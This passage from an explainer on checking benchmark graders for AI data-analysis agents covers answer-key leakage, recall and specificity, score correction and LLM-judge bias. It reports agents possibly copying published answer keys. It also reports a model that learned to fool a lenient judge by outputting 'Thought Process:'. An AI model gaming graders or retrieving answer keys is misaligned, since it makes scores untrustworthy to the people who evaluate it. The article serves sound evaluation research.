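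*Kimi K3*, a model card from the Chinese company Moonshot, reports more recent scores on the original OfficeQA Pro, 63.3% for Kimi K3 and 69.9% for Claude Fable 5. According to the card, Moonshot supplied the whole archive as page images with no machine-readable text and ran both models in Anthropic's Claude Code. The card doesn't mention blocking the answer keys or giving zero for retrieved answers. Databricks' own run of Fable 5 on page images scored 57.9%, 12 points lower. Differences in tools and settings could easily explain the gap, and there is no evidence that the agents found any answer keys, but only a record of the pages they visited could rule that out.

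A benchmark builder who gives zero for retrieved answers has to define what counts as one. Some questions require looking up an exchange rate. Finding a page that prints the annual total, instead of adding up twelve months, is a shortcut that many employers would welcome. Copying from a page that contains the benchmark question and its answer key is cheating. The final number may be identical in these cases, so a grader needs the agent's search log to tell them apart.

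Keeping the answer key secret, as DABstep does for most of its tasks, is a better defence. Another option is to change a few figures in the files and recalculate the key. An agent that still returns the original answer probably got it from memory or the web. This works best with invented or anonymised data, because changing a historical Treasury figure would penalise an agent that sensibly checked it against an outside source.

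### A grading procedure

Builders can keep exact match and still separate these outcomes:

1. **Offer a way to abstain.** Give agents a reply such as "Cannot determine", distinct from "Not Applicable", and state in the prompt what abstentions and errors are worth.
2. **Record the outcome.** Mark each run as correct, wrong or abstained, with crashes and missing answers counted separately. Publish all the counts.
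3. **Trace the figures.** For a sample of both correct and wrong answers, find the source of every number that went into the final calculation, and of every rule or formula the agent applied.
4. **Name the problem.** If an input has no source, record a hallucination. If the sources are real but the agent misread or misused them, record an ordinary error.

For the income-tax regression, a reviewer would match each of the fourteen receipts to a cell in a particular table, then rerun the code. The agent's record should show that it opened the right page before it used the number, and the row, column, year and unit should all fit the question. Finding the same number somewhere in the archive isn't enough, because the Bulletins contain so many numbers that almost any invented three-digit figure will appear on some page.

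## Checking the grader

A reviewer who traces an agent's figures by hand sometimes finds a correct answer that the grader failed, or a wrong one that it passed. Builders measure how often this happens by comparing the grader's verdicts with those of people who read the same outputs.

### Labelling a sample

The outputs should come from real runs, because agents write answers in forms that people wouldn't think to invent. The sample should cover several agents, every type of answer (numbers, lists, names, "Not Applicable") and both of the grader's verdicts. If one verdict is rare, a random sample will contain too few examples of it, so builders can label equal numbers of outputs that the grader passed and failed, then weight the results by how often each verdict occurs.

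Suppose a grader passes 300 of 1,000 answers and fails 700. Reviewers label 100 of each, and find that 2 of the passes are wrong and 10 of the fails are correct. Multiplying the first group by three and the second by seven gives estimates for all 1,000 answers:

| | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 294 | 6 | 300 |
| Grader fails | 70 | 630 | 700 |
| Total | 364 | 636 | 1,000 |

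A grader's *recall* is the share of correct answers that it passes, here 294 of 364, or 81%. Its *specificity* is the share of wrong answers that it fails, here 630 of 636, or 99%. Its *precision* is the share of the answers it passes that are correct, here 98%. Reviewers who forgot to scale up their counts would calculate a recall of 98 out of 108, or 91%, and conclude that the grader fails 9% of correct answers instead of 19%.

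Two people should label each answer separately, without seeing the grader's verdict, since someone who knows an answer passed may not look hard for a mistake. They need the question, the answer key and the agent's full output. They also need a way to report that the key looks wrong, so a bad key doesn't count as a grading error.

The next step is to measure how often the two people agree. The raw percentage can mislead. If two people each labelled a random 10% of the answers as correct, they would still agree 82% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). *Cohen's kappa* removes the agreement that chance would produce:

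kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If kappa is low, people can't tell what counts as correct, and the builders should clarify the questions or the labelling instructions before they blame the grader.

Once the two people have settled their disagreements, the builders can sort the grader's errors by cause and repair the rule. They should then test it on fresh outputs, because a wider tolerance might correct every false rejection in the first sample but also accept slightly wrong answers that the sample didn't contain. They should also rerun the old sample to see whether the grader now misgrades answers it used to grade correctly.

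### DABstep's 75 answers

Egg and colleagues checked DABstep's scorer on 75 answers to easy and hard tasks, written by GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3. Two annotators labelled the answers independently, agreed on 73 of them (97.3%, kappa 0.94), and settled the other two by discussion. The scorer matched their final labels on all 75.

That is a good result, but 75 answers can't rule out a modest error rate. If the scorer is right with probability *q* on each answer, the chance that it gets all 75 right is *q*^75. The exact lower limit of a two-sided 95% interval is the value of *q* at which that chance falls to 2.5%:

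0.025^(1/75) ≈ 0.952

The scorer's true accuracy could therefore be as low as 95.2%. Egg and colleagues give a lower limit of 96.2%, which is close to the one-sided 95% limit (0.05^(1/75), or 96.1%). Using 95.2% instead raises the highest plausible error rate from 3.8% to 4.8%.

The 75 answers also have to cover two kinds of error, and only the wrong answers could have exposed a false acceptance. The paper doesn't report how many answers were correct, but the kappa gives a rough idea. With 97.3% observed agreement, a kappa of 0.94 implies chance agreement of about 56%, which two annotators would reach if each put about a third of the answers in one category and two-thirds in the other. The sample therefore contained roughly 25 correct answers and 50 wrong ones, or the reverse.

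Some of the 75 may also have been redundant, because DABstep's hard tasks are variants of a few core questions. If the scorer can handle a list of fee rules for March, it can probably handle one for April. The agents were also early ones, and later agents may write their answers differently. It is unclear from the published description whether the annotators could see the scorer's verdicts, or if the check came before or after the builders changed the scorer.

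### How many labels are enough

When a check finds no errors, the *rule of three* gives a quick upper limit on the error rate. If the grader errs on a share *e* of answers, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* answers is (1 − *e*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *e* gives approximately:

*e* = 3 / *n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. For 75 answers the limit is 4%. This limit is one-sided, so it is slightly lower than the two-sided limit of 4.8%.

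To show with 95% confidence that a grader's error rate is below 1%, builders need to label 300 answers and find no grading errors. If they find one error, they need about 475 labels, and if they find two, about 630. At two minutes per answer, two people who each label all 300 would need 20 hours in total. If a grader errs on 1% of answers, a check of only 75 answers has a 47% chance of finding no errors.

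The limit applies separately to each kind of error. Recall is measured only on correct answers, so 300 labels on a mix of correct and incorrect answers don't establish a recall of 99%. False acceptances are easier to look for because they occur only among the answers the grader passed.

### Correcting a score

If builders know a grader's recall and specificity, they can estimate what the score would have been without its mistakes. Let *t* be the share of answers that are really correct. The grader passes most of these, plus a few of the wrong ones:

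observed = recall × *t* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *t*)

Solving for *t* gives the corrected score:

*t* = (observed + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, also includes the formula as it was before rearranging.

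LAMBDA's answers to the QRData questions are a convenient example. The program with the keyword search gave LAMBDA a score of 40.5%, with a recall of 86.1% and no false acceptances. If its specificity really is 1, the corrected score is:

0.405 / 0.861 ≈ 47.1%

If its specificity is 0.96, which the sample doesn't quite rule out, the corrected score is lower:

(0.405 − 0.04) / (0.861 − 0.04) ≈ 44.5%

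The 47.1% matches the human annotator's count only because the recall comes from the same 153 answers. The formula becomes useful when people label one sample and the builders apply the resulting recall to thousands of other answers, but the uncertainty in the recall then carries over to the corrected score. Zheng and Hsu's estimate has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 78% (a corrected score of 52%) to 94% (a corrected score of 43%).

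False acceptances matter most when scores are low, because there are more wrong answers to accept. In early 2025, o4-mini scored 14.55% on DABstep's hard tasks. If the scorer accepted 6% of wrong answers and rejected no correct ones, the corrected score would be 9.1%, and more than a third of the apparent successes would be false. There is no sign that DABstep's scorer is that lenient, but a check in which it rejected all of 50 wrong answers can't rule out a 6% false-acceptance rate. On a benchmark where agents score 90%, the same rate would add less than one percentage point.

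If the formula gives a negative score, at least one input is wrong. For example, if the grader accepts 4% of wrong answers, an observed score of 3% is impossible except by chance. The formula also fails when recall and specificity add up to 1, because the grader then passes correct and wrong answers at the same rate.

### Graders that treat agents differently

An error that affects every agent equally lowers all the scores but usually doesn't change the ranking. Unequal errors are worse because they can distort the ranking. Suppose two agents are each right half the time, and the grader never accepts a wrong answer. It accepts 95% of the correct answers from the agent that returns bare numbers, but only 80% from the one that wraps them in explanation. The first agent scores 47.5% and the second 40%, so a reader would wrongly conclude that the first is the better analyst.

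Anthropic found a case like this in BenchCAD, a benchmark in which models write code that reproduces a mechanical part from pictures. The grader accepted only one kind of object and stopped with an error if the code returned another, even when the geometry was equivalent. Anthropic noticed the problem with models such as GPT-5.5, which had a different coding style. It changed the grader to accept both kinds, and the benchmark's public code now includes the fix.

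A strict grader can underrate stronger models more than weaker ones. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used programs that check answers to maths problems. One program accepted an average of 92% of the correct answers from models that reason at length, well below its rate for weaker models. Huang and colleagues explain that only strong models solve the more complex problems, whose answers are harder for a program to recognise. Suppose, for illustration, that the share of correct answers accepted falls from 97% to 92% while true accuracy rises from 60% to 75%. The score then rises from 58% to 69%, which leaves out over a quarter of the improvement.

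The remedy is to estimate recall separately for each agent. With 50 correct answers from each, the margin of error would be about ±6 points for a recall of 95% and ±11 points for a recall of 80%. A sample of that size is large enough to detect a difference of 15 points but not one of 5.

### Comparison with sampling error

Even a perfect grader leaves a score uncertain, because a different set of questions would have produced a different result. For a score *s* on *n* independent questions, the 95% margin is roughly:

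1.96 × √(*s* × (1 − *s*) / *n*)

Claude Fable 5.1 scored 69.0% on the 133 questions of OfficeQA Pro, with a margin of error of about 8 points either way. No whole number of correct answers out of 133 rounds to 69.0%, so the score is probably an average over several runs. Averaging reduces the effect of chance within each run, but not the uncertainty from testing only these 133 questions. Readers who care only about these questions can ignore the margin, but most want to know how the agent would do on similar ones.

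By comparison, a grader with 95% recall and no false acceptances would lower a true score of 72.6% to 69.0%. That 3.6-point error is well within the sampling error on 133 questions. On 2,000 questions, the sampling margin shrinks to 2 points, but the grader's error stays at 3.6 points and always lowers the score. Checking the grader carefully therefore matters more on larger benchmarks.

### Programs and LLM judges

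Most recent tests of graders use maths and reasoning problems, because developers train models on these problems and use automatic graders to decide which answers to reward. The results apply only partly to data analysis, but the tests cover far more answers than any check of a data-analysis benchmark.

Grading programs rarely pass a wrong answer, but they reject some correct ones. All three that Huang and colleagues tested had a precision above 99%. Their recall averaged 86% but fell to 78% on a harder set of maths problems, and one program's recall was only 47% on general science. The researchers used GPT-4o's labels as the reference, after checking 1,000 of them against human labels (kappa 0.93).

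Much of a program's recall depends on its settings. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which four configurations of common maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correct answers, each rewritten in an equivalent form. For one configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) gives an example in which the answer key was a list of ten numbers and the model put the same ten numbers in two boxes instead of one. One version of a checker accepted the answer and another rejected it.

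The same audit found an error that would matter in data analysis. One checker wrongly accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more. A relative tolerance of 0.01% would have the same effect.

LLM judges make more varied errors. On a set of 500 maths problems, according to Gupta and Joshi, a program wrongly rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. An LLM judge rejected 16.2% of the correct answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones. Applied to two imaginary agents, these rates would give:

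| Agent's true accuracy | Score from the program | Score from the LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 53.8% | 63.7% |
| 10% | 9.0% | 38.6% |

For the stronger agent, the LLM's score is closer to the true score than the program's is, although the LLM gets 23% of the verdicts wrong and the program only 6%. The LLM accepts some wrong answers and rejects some correct ones, and these errors happen to cancel out. An accurate average score therefore doesn't show that a grader judges individual answers well. For the weaker agent, the errors don't cancel out, and the LLM's score is almost four times too high.

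Other LLM judges are much better than that one. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, compared graders on 2,000 answers, half of them correct, and on 1,000 disputed answers about which five LLMs had split three to two. At least two people labelled every answer, and another settled any disagreement. These are the shares of verdicts that matched the human labels:

| Grader | Ordinary, numbers | Ordinary, all types | Disputed, numbers | Disputed, all types |
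|---|---|---|---|---|
| math-verify (a program) | 85.6% | 67.0% | 84.5% | 76.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.8% | 93.2% | 71.4% | 72.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 98.0% | 95.9% | 84.1% | 87.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88.8% | 83.3% | 54.4% | 54.7% |
| xVerify-0.5B | 79.6% | 82.5% | 60.3% | 78.1% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 94.2% | 92.6% | 80.6% | 87.9% |
| Failing every answer | 50.0% | 50.0% | – | 70.9% |

On ordinary answers, good LLM judges were much more accurate than the program. Text answers lowered the program's average most, because it graded only 51.6% of them correctly. On disputed answers, the order partly reversed. The program graded disputed numbers more accurately than every LLM tested, although gpt-oss-120b came within half a percentage point.

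The disputed set is hard for LLMs by design. It consists of answers on which five models, including Llama 3.3, split three to two, so those five could average at most about 60% on it. The set also favours strict graders, since 709 of its 1,000 answers are wrong. A grader that failed every answer would score 70.9%, and GPT-4o scored 72.6%. The set contains so many wrong answers because larger models were more likely to accept them, as Yan and colleagues observed. The judges in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better.

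Some developers have trained small models only to check answers. *xVerify* (2025) reported that even its smallest model beat every other method except GPT-4o. The labels for those tests came partly from GPT-4o, which may have raised GPT-4o's score. In the tests by Yan and colleagues, xVerify's smallest model was less accurate than GPT-4o-mini on ordinary answers, 82.5% against 92.9%, but more accurate on disputed ones. The models in *CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) have a third verdict, "invalid", for outputs that break off, repeat themselves endlessly or decline to answer, and for faulty questions.

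Liu and colleagues left numerical answers out of their own test set when the acceptable margin of error was unclear. That is sensible for a general test, but it removes the cases that cause the most trouble in data analysis. A judge's high score on their set is therefore little help in predicting whether it will mark 0.0890 wrong when the key is 0.0812.

A few data-analysis benchmarks have checked their graders directly. *ConDABench* (Dutta, Gupta and colleagues) used GPT-4o to grade conversational data-analysis agents, and GPT-4o's verdicts matched human labels 88.1% of the time. *AIDABench* (Yang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement with experts of over 95% for LLM judges of questions and spreadsheets, and over 90% for a judge of charts. These figures can't be used to correct a score, because an agreement rate doesn't distinguish false rejections from false acceptances. Charts and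 free-form answers are also harder to grade than a number that can be compared with an answer key.

Many builders combine the two kinds of grader, as Zheng and Hsu did, and show the LLM only the answers that the program marked wrong. Huang and colleagues gained about three points of recall this way while keeping precision above 98%. Nearly all the false acceptances in this setup come from the LLM. The small LLMs that Huang and colleagues tried in this role were right in only 66% to 90% of the cases they passed. The LLM usually passes few answers (eight in Zheng and Hsu's case), so a person can read every one.

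### Judges that favour their relatives

An LLM judge may grade answers from its own model family more leniently. In 2024, Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found that language models could often recognise their own summaries, and that models better at this also favoured their own summaries more. A judge that compares a number with an answer key has much less room for favouritism, but it still has to decide which number is the agent's answer and whether the format is close enough.

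Dutta and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge and left it out of the models they tested, so that it would not grade its own work. This solves only part of the problem, because they tested other OpenAI models and OpenAI's o3 came first. In AIDABench, the judges were also among the models tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the spreadsheets and scored highest on them, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview graded the charts and scored highest on them when each model's best of three attempts counted. This may be a coincidence, since both were among the strongest models tested, and Claude also led on the questions, which a model from another developer graded.

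Builders with human labels can test a judge for favouritism by comparing its false-acceptance rate on answers from its own model family with its rate on answers from other models. Without such labels, an easier check is to regrade the same answers with a judge from a different developer. A change in the ranking would be a reason to have people review the answers whose grades changed.

Adding LLM judges helps less than one might expect, because LLMs tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models together provided about as much information as two independent judges.

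### Answers without content

Some LLM judges mark responses correct even when they contain no answer. Gupta and Joshi describe tests in which judges received only a single symbol, such as a colon, or a stock opening such as "Thought Process:". On average, Llama 3 70B accepted 80.6% of these responses, Qwen2.5 72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. The rate reached 95.1% in some combinations of judge and dataset, and larger judges weren't reliably better at rejecting these responses.

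Models that train against such a judge can learn to fool it. In one experiment, 94% of a model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". Huang and colleagues also found that empty or garbled text fooled judges that write out their reasoning before the verdict, including judges trained specifically for grading. Judges that give the verdict directly, like xVerify, were harder to fool.

A crash or a time limit can leave an agent's output with an opening phrase and no answer, although an agent is unlikely to submit just a colon on purpose. To check that the grader rejects such outputs, benchmark builders can give it a few hundred empty strings, symbols and stock phrases before the first real run. The test needs no human labels because all of these answers should fail.

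### Auditing disagreements

If a benchmark has two graders that work differently, their disagreements are a good place to look for mistakes. In *Back to Basics*, Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) did this for agents that carry out tasks on imitation websites. One grader was a set of programs that checked the server's log of the agent's actions. The other was an LLM judge that also looked at screenshots. The two graders agreed on 93.1% of 3,689 attempts, with a kappa of 0.85.

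For an earlier version of the tasks, a person who couldn't see either verdict labelled 120 of 3,759 attempts. The sample contained a high share of disagreements:

| Verdicts | Attempts | Labelled | Judge right | Programs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 1,235 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Both fail | 2,256 | 30 | 27 | 27 |
| Only the judge passes | 187 | 36 | 34 | 2 |
| Only the programs pass | 81 | 24 | 7 | 19 |

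The last row contains a small mistake. When two graders disagree about a pass, exactly one of them is right, so 7 and 19 should add up to 24, but they add up to 26. Correcting either number would change that grader's overall accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points.

The judge was right about 98 of the 120 labelled attempts, or 82%. Because the sample contained so many hard cases, the judge's accuracy was higher when scaled up to all the attempts, at 92.2%. The programs' accuracy was 88.9%. A second person labelled the same attempts. The two people agreed on 93.2% of those that neither found unclear, so by that standard the judge was nearly as reliable as another human.

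The most important result is in the second row, where the agent had actually succeeded in 3 of the 30 attempts that both graders failed. At that rate, 2,256 attempts would contain about 226 shared mistakes, roughly three-quarters of all the judge's errors. Reviewing only the disagreements would have missed them. These mistakes also lower the scores. The judge passed 38% of the attempts and the programs 35%, while the human labels imply a success rate of about 45%. The estimate of 226 rests on only three cases, and the true number could be anywhere from about 50 to 600. Even so, an audit clearly needs to include some cases on which the graders agree.

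Pham-Dinh and colleagues also tested the graders on cases with known answers. They took 183 recordings of people completing the tasks correctly and made failed versions by cutting the recordings just before the last required step. Each grader wrongly accepted 6 of 182 such versions (3.3%), and neither accepted an attempt in which nothing happened. Over all 549 cases, the programs were 98.9% accurate. This figure is inflated because the researchers had already excluded every recording that the programs rejected, and a third of the cases were empty attempts.

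The human audit found eight tasks with faulty requirements. For example, one check on joining an online meeting passed agents that hadn't entered the passcode. The researchers fixed these tasks, then reviewed all the others and corrected more. The published scores use the repaired graders, so the accuracy figures from the audit don't strictly apply to them. A second, smaller audit on fresh attempts would have measured the repaired graders' accuracy.

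The same method would suit DABstep. Its scoring program and an LLM judge could both grade an agent's 450 answers. If they agreed as often as the web graders did, they would disagree on about 31 answers. Two people could label those and 60 others in a day.

### Replaying reference runs

Anyone who rebuilds a benchmark's software can also check that the copy works like the original by replaying recorded runs through it. Anthropic did this for Toolathlon, the benchmark of office work. The benchmark's builders had published complete records of runs by eight models, and Anthropic replayed these through its own copy of the tasks and graders. No model runs again, so a changed verdict must come from the software and not from a model behaving differently the second time.

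Some tasks depend on live data, so a verdict can change even if the software is identical. Anthropic therefore saved a snapshot of the financial data and pinned the versions of the programs involved. After confirming its graders, it could attribute the three-point gap between its scores and the public leaderboard's to the runs that produced no output.

Replay can show that two graders agree, but an exact copy of a faulty grader will also pass. Anthropic knew of a few faults in the original checks, such as an answer key that uses a code repository's old name, and left them in place so that scores would stay comparable. It argues that these faults affect all models equally. That is true if no model can pass the affected tasks, but not if a check rejects only certain ways of completing them, as BenchCAD's grader did.

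DABstep's builders could make replay possible for their scorer by publishing labelled answers to the public developer tasks. Anyone could then rescore those answers after each update to the scorer and check whether any verdicts changed.
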